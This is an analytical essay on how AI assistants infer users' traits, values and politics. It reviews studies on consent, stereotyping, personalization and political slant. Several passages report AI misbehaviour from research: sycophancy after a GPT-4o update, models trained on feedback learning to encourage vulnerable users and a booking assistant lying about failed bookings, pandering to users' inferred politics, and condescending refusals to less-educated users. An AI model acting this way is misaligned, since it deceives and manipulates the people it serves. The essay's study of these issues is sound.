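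Participants did not always welcome accurate inferences. They rated 166 inferences as accurate but thought 23 of those were not useful for the system to know. One participant accepted an inference about how she planned things but could not see how it would be useful to ChatGPT. Others were uncomfortable with accurate inferences about gender identity or unpublished research. Participants were also uncomfortable with 22 inferences they considered inaccurate, including one that presented a single request as a habit.

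The table shows how comfortable participants were with different uses of the inferences, on average.

| Who would use the inference, and why | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to choose ads | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

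Even the nine participants who were most concerned about privacy gave the AI company an average rating of 3.56. People explained that they had chosen to deal with the company but not with advertisers. However, each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings do not show whether participants objected to advertisers receiving the inferences or to the inferences being used for advertising.

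One participant found visible recommendations, like those in ads, less intrusive than changes to how ChatGPT talked to them: "I think that's when it gets creepy." This is only one person's view, but it is a direct objection to tailoring, and other participants could easily have shared it despite the high average for improving conversations.

The sample was small and very familiar with AI. It also included only people willing to let a research tool analyze their ChatGPT histories, which may have made the results too favorable. But the tool deliberately chose sensitive inferences for about half of the ratings, so participants might have been more comfortable with a typical selection. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, and ChatGPT might not draw or use the same ones.

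The study also did not test silent tailoring, because participants saw every inference they rated and could check the evidence for it. It came closer to testing whether people endorse an inference once they know about it. Many did, which suggests that they would allow some tailoring if asked. But under silent tailoring, even users who would have agreed are not asked. People can also be comfortable with an influence they don't understand, so high ratings would not settle whether the tailoring respects their autonomy.

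### Can it be paternalistic to make people choose?

A provider could avoid silent inference by making every user choose. Sunstein (2014), in *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism*, argues that forcing people to choose can also fail to respect their autonomy, because some people choose not to choose. They may be busy, doubt their own judgment or want to avoid regretting a bad decision. For example, a woman who lets her husband plan their vacations has not lost control of her life. If people are the best judges of their own interests, as John Stuart Mill argued, they should also be able to judge when to leave a decision to someone else.

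Whether requiring people to choose is paternalistic depends on the reason for it. An employer is being paternalistic if it makes staff pick a pension plan because it thinks deciding is good for them, even though they would prefer a default. A state that makes drivers decide whether to become organ donors is not being paternalistic, because its purpose is to help other people. An assistant's provider may ask how much detail a user wants simply because it doesn't know. But it would be paternalistic to insist on an answer to make users more self-reliant if they would rather leave the matter to the assistant.

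Sunstein recommends "simplified active choosing", which means asking people whether they want to choose for themselves or accept a default. He admits that this still bothers people who don't want to answer any questions. He also accepts that people cannot delegate everything. They can't sell themselves into slavery or give someone else their vote, and perhaps they should not let others decide their religious convictions. In *Autonomy by Default*, he adds that a free society cannot classify people as Christians or Democrats by default.

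Sunstein's argument is a weaker defense of silent tailoring than it may seem. A user who never knew there was a decision to make has not chosen to leave it to the assistant. Sunstein replies that it is sometimes reasonable to infer that people would rather not choose. But the provider would then be using one unannounced inference about a user to justify making others. And even a user who doesn't want to choose may not want the assistant to profile her. Giving everyone the same default would also spare her from choosing.

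Sunstein also cites an experiment on end-of-life care that gives providers less reason to be silent. The researchers told people that a default had been chosen because defaults affect what people decide, and this made essentially no difference to their decisions. If the same is true of assistants, a provider could tell users about an inferred default and keep most of its benefits. However, the researchers did not present the default as an inference about each person, which people might have minded more.

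### Does agreeing once cover later inferences?

Users may agree to personalization once and forget about it, while the assistant keeps drawing conclusions about them for years. Whether the first decision authorizes the later inferences depends partly on what an autonomous life is. Wall describes two views. On the first, a person must keep making her own decisions. On the second, she need only have autonomously chosen the life she now leads, even if it leaves her little freedom. Wall's example is Mill's claim that Mormon women freely entered polygamous marriages, which Mill regarded as a form of slavery. On the second view, such a woman would still be living autonomously.

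Wall adopts the first view but does not conclude that people must keep all their options open. Making a binding commitment, such as marriage, is one way to lead a life on one's own terms. A commitment becomes a problem for autonomy when it leaves a person with too few options.

Agreeing to let an assistant remember things is much less drastic, because a user can usually turn memory off. But she does not know what she has agreed to. If she lets an assistant learn how she likes its answers, she can foresee what kind of inferences it will make, though not each one. She might not foresee that it will also infer whether she is lonely. One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants said, "Oh, my God, it knows," when she saw an inference that she might be socially isolated, which agreeing to use ChatGPT had not prepared her for.

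Another participant disagreed, valuing help with emails more than the privacy lost, and said, "I've basically, like, consented and signed away that violation." But this participant had already seen a selection of the inferences, which most users never do. Monteiro and colleagues also found that people distinguished between describing themselves to ChatGPT and giving it material for a task. One participant had brainstormed about acting for a course and did not think this showed an interest in acting. People may agree to let their words be used for one purpose without agreeing to a lasting record of what those words suggest.

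The system may change after a user agrees to it. Someone who accepted ChatGPT's memory in 2024 did not agree to the much broader process that OpenAI added later. Where memory is on by default, as it is in Claude, some users never chose it in the first place. Anthropic's separate opt-in for sensitive facts is better in this respect, because it shows users what kind of information they are agreeing to store.

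In other work, Enoch points out that the moral force of consent depends strongly on background conditions, and that people usually choose from a heavily restricted set of options. A user who must accept all personalization for the assistant to remember anything useful has less choice than one who can accept some kinds and refuse others.

A user's single agreement to tailoring can reasonably cover inferences she did not foresee in detail, if she could foresee their kind and can easily withdraw. But the option to withdraw gives her little protection if tailoring is silent, because she may never learn of the inference that would have changed her mind.

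### Is picking from a short menu autonomous?

A user who chooses among ChatGPT's seven personalities has several usable options, unlike Raz's man in the pit, and she can write her own instructions if she likes none of them. Wall argues that more options are not always better for autonomy, because their quality matters too. He judges quality both by whether the options appeal to the person and by whether they are really worthwhile. Some options, he argues, can even make it harder for people to carry out their own plans, like the sirens' song in the story of Ulysses, which nobody who hears it can resist.

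A personality that constantly flatters users might tempt them in a milder way. Raz thought bad options add nothing to the value of autonomy, so on his view users would lose nothing if a provider left this one out. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) concludes that his claim is too strong, and Wall argues that some people may need access to bad options. A provider could still have good reason to leave out the flattering personality, but it could not assume users' autonomy would be unaffected.

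People can also take an option without having a reason for it. Sunstein mentions Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser's distinction between *choosing*, which people do for reasons, and *picking*, which is more like tossing a coin. A user who can't tell from the labels how Friendly differs from Candid may just pick one. She has sovereignty in Enoch's sense, because nobody else made the decision, but her pick is weak evidence of her values, and an accurate inference might fit them better. The main advantage of choice is then that she knows a setting exists and where to change it.

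A choice matters even less if the system does not act on it. Wall imagines a person who picks the best of what she thinks are several options, then learns that it was the only one. She got what she wanted, but she would still feel that her choice had lacked something important. A ChatGPT user can be worse off than this person if a saved memory overrides the personality she selected, because she does not even get what she wanted.

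## Is it unfair to tailor answers to a group trait?

The retired physics teacher who gets a simplified answer because of two spelling mistakes could object both to the secrecy and to the assistant being wrong about her. Another patient, who did leave school at fifteen, could accept the guess but object that it got her a worse answer. Either could also say that nobody should judge a person by statistics about people like her, even if the guess is right and the answer is good.

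Researchers can measure how often guesses are wrong and whether answers get worse, but it is a philosophical question whether judging people by their group is wrong in itself.

### Guesses that override what users say

Jiang and colleagues found that models do worse with users who defy a stereotype. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested whether a stereotype can outweigh what a user says about herself. They built 14,000 artificial conversations from templates. The user introduces herself, sometimes stating her age, gender, race or social status, and then asks for advice in six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The topics are neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of some group, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men. In the hardest conversations, she says she belongs to one group and then brings up things that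 people associate with another.

Neplenbroek and colleagues ran these conversations on three small open models: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the user's group from a model's activations. They also had the user ask about herself, either directly ("What is my race?") or indirectly, for example by asking for a story about her at a festival from her culture.

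When users had not stated their race, stereotypically Asian topics raised the share of conversations in which the model's probe classified the user as Asian from 7.4% to 98.8% for Gemma and from zero to 24.6% for Llama. Asking a model directly is a poor way to find out what it has inferred. The models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time when asked, but Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop when a user who had talked about stereotypically Asian topics requested the festival story.

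Stating an identity reduced the effect but did not always remove it. When users told Gemma they were white or non-binary and then raised topics associated with another group, the probe picked that other group more often than the stated one. With Llama, the probe picked the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations, even though users had stated their gender.

To correct this, Neplenbroek and colleagues used the probe to push the model's activations toward the stated group while it was answering. By the end of the conversation, the models treated the stated group as the most likely one in more than 77% of cases, and in every case for many groups. If the push was too strong, the answer was only the group's name. For users who had stated nothing, the researchers pushed toward "no information" instead, but this made answers to indirect questions mention the stereotyped group even more often.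 The method therefore can't reliably stop a model from assuming a group when the user hasn't stated one.

Most real conversations contain fewer than six stereotyped topics in a row. The probe is also imperfect, since it drifted toward classifying Gemma and Llama users as children even when the topics were neutral. The percentages are better evidence that stereotypes shift a model's representation of the user than of how strong that representation is.

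### What real users want and get

For *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues had 800 people in the United States paste 13 standard questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts in April and May 2025, with personalization turned on. The participants were divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The researchers also surveyed 1,200 people about which questions they would want a chatbot to personalize.

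Most differences between the answers these groups received were not statistically significant. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women. Gemini's suggestions of credit cards and neighborhoods also differed by gender, and there is preliminary evidence that men saw cards with slightly higher fees and neighborhoods with slightly higher incomes. US law prohibits advertisers from targeting housing and credit ads by gender, but it is unclear how the prohibition applies to a chatbot's advice.

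Some users got less tailoring than they wanted. ChatGPT recommended both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people and Ethiopian food to four. It suggested a dating app for queer people to 14 of 77 queer users. It also recommended Grindr, which mainly serves queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men. Wang and colleagues conclude that the chatbots personalized more than people wanted on five of the seven topics that the survey also covered. However, they counted every recommendation outside the five most common as personalized, so random variation between answers inflates their measure of personalization.

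The survey suggests that tailoring by group is hard to get right because the groups more interested in it also worried more about stereotypes. Black respondents wanted answers to take account of race for 16.7% of questions, compared with 11.1% for White respondents, and women were more interested than men in tailoring by gender. The table gives average worry about stereotypes on a scale from 0 to 10.

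| Respondents | Worry about generic answers | Worry about stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| White | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Women | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Men | 5.3 | 3.6 |

Wang and colleagues call this a "double bind". A Black user risks stereotyped answers if she turns personalization on, and she may get answers that suit someone else if she turns it off.

Wang and colleagues also show that experiments with invented users can exaggerate how much a model tailors its answers to a group trait. When they added "Keep in mind that I am Black" to a request for films, GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* every time, compared with 6% of the time for White users. Only one of the 400 real ChatGPT users, half of whom were Black, got that recommendation. Neplenbroek and colleagues' percentages may be exaggerated for the same reason. But Wang and colleagues compared users only by race and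 gender, so their results don't rule out that some people get worse answers because of their education or their English.

### When the answer gets worse

The best-known early evidence on those users comes from *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), which tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking, including one in which it told the user that a question seemed "outside the scope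 of your life experiences in your small village".

Those models are long out of date, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies, mostly written by a model, were probably caricatures. Newer models still show gaps. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) reports that all four models it tested gave simpler explanations to students with low-income profiles, in both India and the United States. Caste, race and gender made no significant difference in most conditions. Family income is weak evidence of whether a particular student can follow a proof, so a low-income student who is good at mathematics has reason to complain about both the wrong guess and the worse answer. In an example from *Who's Asking?* (2025), a model refused to answer a retiree's question about Parkinson's disease, apparently because it treated his question as a request for medical advice. It answered the same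 question correctly when given no information about the user.

But some users get worse answers even when the model makes no guess about their group. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 open models 5,000 writing requests in more and less fluent English. When a request scored one point higher on one of several four-point fluency scales, the answer's quality rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5. Using a model ten times as large raised quality by about 0.21 points. The models did not copy users' misspellings, but they tended to answer poorly organized requests with poorly organized text. Zhou and colleagues suggest that clarity may explain part of the quality gap, since a model can't do a task well if it misunderstands the request.

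*PersonaCUABench* (2026) also suggests that wording alone matters. It tested nine models that operate a computer for the user. Average task completion fell from 0.69 with the original instructions to 0.40 for simulated older users and 0.50 for simulated experts, whom a model has no obvious reason to underestimate. As with Jin and colleagues' dialect rewrites, rewording a request can change the task.

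A user can be worse off without being stereotyped if the model misunderstands her and gives a poor answer. Stopping the model from making inferences would not help her. It needs to get better at working out what she means, or ask her.

### Treating people as individuals

*Differences That Make a Difference* describes a well-qualified young woman who has never considered leaving work to raise children. An employer that relies on statistics about women may still expect her to leave, and she might protest that she shouldn't be judged by her group.

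One reply is that evidence about an individual is also statistical. Suppose 80% of people who make spelling mistakes like the physics teacher's want a simple answer. She also mentions that she taught physics for thirty years, and people who want a detailed answer are twelve times as likely to say something like this as people who want a simple one. The odds that she wants a simple answer drop from 4 to 1 in favor to 3 to 1 against. Her career is much better evidence than her spelling, but it too is evidence only because of what other people with such careers tend to want.

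The legal scholar Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, accepts this but still thinks the woman's protest can be justified. Writing about how US courts treat racial classifications, he argues that people are individuals in the morally important sense because they are autonomous. Respecting them as individuals means taking seriously the choices by which they have defined themselves and remembering that they can choose differently in future. This allows the use of statistics, but an inference from a group trait becomes disrespectful when it leads us to overlook evidence of what a person has made of her own life.

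On Eidelson's account, an assistant that simplified its answer despite hearing about the teacher's career would fail to treat her as an individual. It would also fail to do so if it recorded "needs simple explanations" and kept applying that note after she had spent six months reading about her condition. But if the assistant had only her spelling to go on, the account would not rule out the guess. She could still complain that the guess was wrong or that it made the answer worse.

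Eidelson adds that by ignoring a group trait, we can fail to treat someone as an individual. If racial bias has distorted some of the measures a college uses to select students, an admissions officer who ignores race will misjudge what applicants have achieved.

### Can a belief wrong someone?

Eidelson is concerned with how people make judgments about others. Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, argues that people can wrong someone just by what they believe about them. Her example is Spencer, a waiter who has read studies showing that Black diners tip less on average. He concludes that the Black diner in his section will tip badly. Basu grants, for the sake of argument, that he has read the evidence correctly and bears no ill will, but she still thinks he wrongs the diner.

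Many philosophers would say that Spencer does nothing wrong unless he acts on the belief, for example by giving the diner worse service. One reason is that people don't control their beliefs as they control their actions. Basu replies that we care about what others think of us as well as how they treat us. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* ("doxastic" means concerning belief) responds directly to views like Basu's. It accepts that actions and attitudes connected with a belief may wrong someone, but denies that the belief itself does.

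Basu's argument is hard to apply to an assistant because it is unclear whether a language model believes anything. If a conversation about miso soup shifts Gemma's activations but no answer changes, it is difficult to say who has wronged the user. A stored note that describes her as poorly educated seems more like an insult, especially if she can read it.

Basu's later work is easier to apply. Basu (2019), in *Radical moral encroachment*, argues that the evidence needed to justify a belief can depend on what is morally at stake. By that standard, an assistant needs little evidence to decide that "bank" means a riverbank and much more to decide that a user is gay or poorly educated. A developer could adopt this rule without settling whether beliefs can wrong people, since acting on a mistaken guess about someone's sexuality can do more harm than misreading a word.

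### When ignoring a trait does harm

Treating everyone alike can also lead to bad answers. The risk of stroke from atrial fibrillation rises with age, and doctors consider a patient's age when they decide whether to prescribe a blood thinner. An assistant that gave a 35-year-old and an 80-year-old the same reassurance might seriously mislead the older one. Age matters because it affects the medical risk directly. By contrast, an assistant that guesses a patient's schooling from their spelling, and then guesses from their schooling what they can understand, might be wrong at either step.

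The level of an explanation can matter a lot too. In an experiment in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), a language model tried to correct people's misconceptions about money. People who got arguments below their level of financial sophistication moved 28.65 points less toward the correct view than people whose arguments matched their level. This is good evidence against giving everyone the simple version. It also suggests that an assistant that underestimates someone like the physics teacher risks giving them a less effective explanation.

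An assistant can tailor answers to a group trait without guessing who has it. It can ask a patient's age in a few words, and a mistake about her risk of stroke would be far worse than the bother of answering.

### Does self-selection remove the complaint?

A user who describes herself can hardly object that the assistant guessed wrong. Eidelson remarks that concerns about how officials assign racial categories seem limited when people can identify themselves or leave the field blank. But an assistant may still infer a user's group after she declines to state it. Many users also don't know there is anything to decline. In Wang and colleagues' study, 68% of the ChatGPT users they asked had not known it had a memory.

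Users who state their identity may still be treated unfairly. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two open models refused more requests from users who said they were Black. In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), chatbots gave college advice to users who stated their race. They mentioned historically Black colleges to Black users, which at least responded to what those users had said. But their explanations to White users disproportionately mentioned a warm climate, although every group had the same preferences. A user may choose to share her race without agreeing to everything a model associates with it.

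A menu can have a stereotype built into its options. Suppose an assistant offered "Standard", "For women" and "For seniors", and the "For seniors" option used simpler words. A 75-year-old cardiologist who didn't want simplified answers would have to pick an option that wasn't labelled for her age group. The menu would also imply that the standard user is a young man.

Even without such labels, the standard option may suit some groups much better than others. Someone who declined all tailoring in 2025 would probably have heard about Italian food. One reason, according to Park and colleagues' model, is that an assistant designed to maximize average utility will ignore a small enough minority. Wang and colleagues suggest making default answers less centered on Western norms, so that majority users share the burden of an imperfect fit. That would be fairer, though it might leave more people with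 answers that don't quite suit them.

A menu can avoid some of these problems by describing the answers instead of the people. Users can choose between a short explanation and one with clinical detail without revealing their age or schooling. A quarter of the people in Wang and colleagues' survey wanted haircut advice to take account of race, but the chatbots' suggestions varied little by race. An assistant could ask about hair texture, which is closer to what a hairdresser needs to know and varies within every racial group.

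## Should an assistant infer a user's political views and values or let the user choose?

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether the government should restrict gender-affirming medical care for minors. The assistant summarizes both sides, and the user then asks what she should think. The political scientist Andy Hall uses this example in *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, a December 2025 essay in his newsletter, Free Systems.

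The assistant could stay neutral and go through the arguments again. It could infer from earlier conversations that the user cares about trans inclusion, and silently give her the best case against restrictions. Or it could ask whether she wants an analysis from an LGBTQ+ rights perspective or a socially conservative one, and use whichever she picks.

As with the two heart patients, the inferred answer and the chosen one could be identical, but only a user who chose the perspective would know they could ask for another. Hall points out that a user who got the inferred answer may not hear about data suggesting that some treatments harm children, or about the stricter guidelines in several European countries. A user the assistant took for a conservative could likewise miss supporters' reasons for allowing the care.

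### Hall's case for a visible menu

Hall thinks users should declare which political perspective they want, because a model that guesses will drift toward agreeing with them. People who ask about politics may be undecided, angry or testing the model, so their wording is poor evidence of what they want. He also expects people to become suspicious once they discover that an assistant has been slanting its answers, as happened with social media.

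His own research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer found that Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans preferred the reverse, but both groups liked neutral answers best. This complicates his claim that an assistant can't realistically stay neutral when users press it for a view. Perhaps people like a neutral first answer but resent a second one after they have asked for more.

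Hall built a prototype that gives a neutral answer and then offers a menu of perspectives. He also sketches three designs for real chatbots:

- The assistant answers, then invites the user to see a deeper analysis from a stated point of view. This asks little of her, but few people may accept.
- The assistant shows answers from different perspectives side by side. Users can't miss the disagreement, but they have more to read, and someone has to decide which perspectives to include.
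- The user picks a persona from a marketplace before she starts. This is the most explicit choice, but most conversations aren't political, and she may forget what she picked.

If companies wrote the personas themselves, they might produce caricatures, so Hall suggests that political groups could help write them or that outsiders could offer personas of their own. He discloses consulting income from a16z crypto, an investment firm, and from Meta, which makes its own AI assistant.

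The essay is a proposal, and Hall lists what nobody has tested. Companies could test whether people end up better informed when an assistant slants its answers without telling them or when they choose the slant themselves, and which approach people consider fairer. They could also measure how much less people use an assistant that makes them choose, and how accurately models guess a user's politics.

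### What the federal guidance covers

Hall presents menus partly as a way to comply with US federal guidance. The guidance does not encourage developers to infer what users want and serve them ideological content to match, although he describes it that way. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out what federal agencies must require when they buy language models. It does not regulate what companies offer the public, and it expires after two years unless the office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) is among the agencies that have issued instructions for applying it.

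The guidance has two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". This exception applies only to ideological judgments, so it does not permit false answers to factual questions, even when the user asks for them.

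The exception easily covers a perspective that the user picked, but not an undisclosed slant, because she didn't ask for it and can't readily see it. However, the rule covers only what developers do intentionally, so it may not apply to a model that learned to agree with users as a side effect of its training.

### How training can teach a model to flatter

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people often give high ratings to answers that agree with them. A model can therefore earn a better rating by guessing a user's opinion and endorsing it than by giving her an accurate answer she dislikes.

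ChatGPT became noticeably more sycophantic in April 2025 after an update to GPT-4o, the model behind it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also saw memory worsen the problem in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory generally does so.

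Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The trial was weak evidence in the new version's favor, since people can enjoy flattery that does them no good. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

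OpenAI's two accounts of the episode don't mention inferred intent, though Hall says the company promised to rely less on it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback. The company also promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities, which lends some support to Hall's preference for menus.

Feedback can also teach a model to single out particular users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on ratings from simulated users. When users' questions revealed their political opinions, the model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views. In another scenario, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful temptations, such as drug use. Only 2% of them were gullible or dependent users who rewarded the chatbot for encouraging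 them to give in. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Even a small group of vulnerable users can affect what a model learns. Suppose 98 of 100 users give a thumbs-up only for sensible advice, and the other 2, who are vulnerable, give one only for encouragement. A model gets 98 thumbs-ups if it gives everyone sensible advice and 2 if it gives everyone encouragement. If it can tell the users apart, it gets 100, so training rewards it for working out who is vulnerable.

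When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues also used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but with the filter, a booking assistant that had previously learned to lie about failed bookings learned to talk users out of booking instead.

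The experiments involved no real users, so they show what this kind of training can do, not how commercial assistants behave. Later research supports the assumption that people reward some harmful answers. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites studies in which users trusted sycophantic chatbots more and gave higher ratings to conversations that risked moving them toward false beliefs or actions against their own values. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports later experiments with real people on public policy, finance and health. It measures how often models use manipulative techniques and how well these work, but not whether feedback teaches models to target susceptible people.

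### How chatbots respond to unstated politics

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok by having a language model play five characters, from a left-wing activist to a right-wing populist. The characters argued about immigration, elections and vaccines without naming their ideology. According to the abstract, the chatbots moved toward the character's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations and recommended different news sources to characters with different politics.

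The chatbots' factual answers changed less. After each conversation, the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT explicitly said no in more than 85% of conversations with centrist and liberal characters, but only 60% to 70% of those with the right-wing populist. Otherwise, it typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before explaining that investigations had found no evidence. Its answers about vaccine safety and the main cause of global warming hardly varied.

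Bisbee and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound, because real users express their politics less clearly than the characters did. Even with the characters' clear statements, GPT-4o sometimes mistook the right-wing populist for the left-wing activist, perhaps because both distrust powerful institutions. An assistant that made this mistake could slant its answers toward the opposite side from the user's.

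### Wrong guesses about what users want

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) suggest that models flatter people partly because they misjudge what people want. The researchers gave models messages from users and asked the models to describe the writer. The models either wrote the three most likely descriptions in their own words or scored the writer from 0 to 1 on nine questions, such as whether the writer wanted validation, emotional support or information.

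Many of the messages asked for personal advice. Some of these were Reddit posts by people who had behaved badly and wondered whether they had. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions for the advice messages. GPT-4o used it for 28% of the Reddit posts and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 27%.

To test whether a model's description of a user is connected to how it answers her, Cheng and colleagues trained probes to predict the scores from the activations of two Llama models, then used the probes to steer the models' answers, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did. When they weakened the assumption that a user wanted validation or emotional support, the replies became less validating and more direct. An automated measure of answer quality fell by at most about 10% at moderate steering strengths, compared with more than 50% when they steered against sycophancy itself.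 The method did little to stop the models from accepting a user's flawed premises and only weakly affected their tendency to endorse factual errors.

Models may misjudge users because they learn from conversations between people. Cheng and colleagues showed crowdworkers messages in which the writer implicitly asked for reassurance. Crowdworkers who judged what the writer wanted from another person chose emotional support or validation 94% of the time, compared with 58% for those who imagined sending the message to an AI system. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since the first group judged a stranger's wishes and the second its own expectations.

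This evidence complicates Hall's case, because more accurate inference might correct the model's wrong guesses. For example, a model may assume that someone asking about a policy wants support for her opinion when she wants information. But Cheng and colleagues did not focus on political questions, and a more accurate model could still flatter a user who wants agreement.

### Can users enclose themselves in a slant they chose?

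A visible menu lets people avoid views they dislike. According to Harrison (2025), Hall himself has raised the worry that an AI chosen for its values might only repeat what its user already believes.

Many people choose a chatbot whose sources match their politics. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) offered 293 Americans two fact-checking chatbots, one drawing on left-leaning outlets such as *The Guardian* and the other on right-leaning ones such as Fox News. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

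Their choices did less harm than one might expect. Both bots ran on GPT-5.1 and had to cite fact-checking sites where possible. Both judged most headlines correctly, though the right-leaning bot was slightly less accurate. When the verdict was correct, trust in true headlines rose by about 1.1 points on a five-point scale, and trust in false ones fell by about 0.9. In a separate experiment, 412 people used both bots, and corrections worked even when they came from the bot with opposing politics. But people also believed the bots' mistakes. When a bot wrongly rejected a true headline, trust in it fell by about a point.

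In *News Customization with AI*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025) ran field experiments with an app that let readers change how complex or opinionated an article was without changing the event it covered. A significant fraction wanted news that matched their politics, but most wanted less opinion and more fact, and this preference lasted. A menu that offers only rival ideologies would serve the majority badly.

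### When describing oneself draws agreement

When a user says who she is, she can also get politically slanted answers she did not choose. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models questions from US opinion surveys and varied how the person asking introduced herself. One version began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

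The table shows how often each model's answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 500 questions that divide the parties. The last column shows how often, on 30 of the most divisive questions, the models picked the answer Democrats prefer as the one the person wanted.

| Introduction | Answers closer to Democrats' (range across models) | Model says she wants the Democratic answer (average) |
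|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative had asked for the model's view and got one much closer to her own party's. A menu that records that a user is a Republican could therefore produce the flattery that Hall wants it to prevent. It would be safer to ask which perspective the user wants for a particular answer, as his prototype does.

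Users sometimes need an assistant to adapt to their stated views. In Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, models recommended parties to hypothetical voters. Changing a voter's position on one policy shifted the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing traits such as gender or region shifted them by 0.5 to 7 points. A voter who asks which party suits her presumably wants the answer to depend on her policy positions rather than her gender.

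The table also casts doubt on the neutral answer that comes first in Hall's prototype. When the person didn't introduce herself, the models usually took her for a researcher or pollster and expected her to want the Democratic answer. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a *Washington Post* test in which GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases, so a more balanced default is possible.

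Stating a conservative identity does not guarantee equal treatment either. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 150,000 conversations based on real online debates. Models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. This is compatible with Törnberg and Schimmel's result, since a model can move far toward a conservative user's views and still be less receptive to her arguments than to a liberal's.

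### Do slanted assistants leave people less informed?

An ordinary chatbot can inform people about politics as effectively as an internet search, according to *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), a UK study. Hall cites research suggesting that people prefer chatbots that share their politics even though those chatbots leave them less informed.

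A slanted answer can also change opinions without stating anything false. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment that found this effect in a study of 1,912 people who read AI summaries of historical events, such as the 1919 Seattle general strike.

Users who know that an assistant slants its advice to please them may still be unable to correct for the slant. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that aims both to be accurate and to please the person it advises. Suppose the evidence for a policy can be weak, mixed or strong, and the user hopes that it is strong. If the assistant says "mixed" whether the evidence is weak or mixed, she can't tell which is true, even if she knows that it does this. Users who don't suspect the slant are worse off, because they treat an answer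 shaped to please them as an accurate report of the evidence.

A one-sided chatbot can also teach people when it represents the other side. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 Americans spent ten minutes talking to a chatbot that played a typical member of the opposing party. Their estimates of that party's views became 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and Democrats, who started with larger misperceptions, improved more. But the researchers assigned these conversations. If most people prefer their own side, as He and colleagues' results suggest, people choosing from a menu might rarely pick the perspective that would teach them most.

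These experiments don't compare a silent slant with a chosen one, so they leave Hall's main question open.

### What a perspective may change

An assistant can adapt an explanation to a user's values without changing the facts. On medical care for minors, it could start with parents' authority for one user and a young person's wishes for another. Whether weak evidence justifies restricting care is partly a question of values, so the chosen perspective can affect the answer. The strength of the evidence does not depend on the user's politics, so the assistant should tell every user if experts disagree about it.

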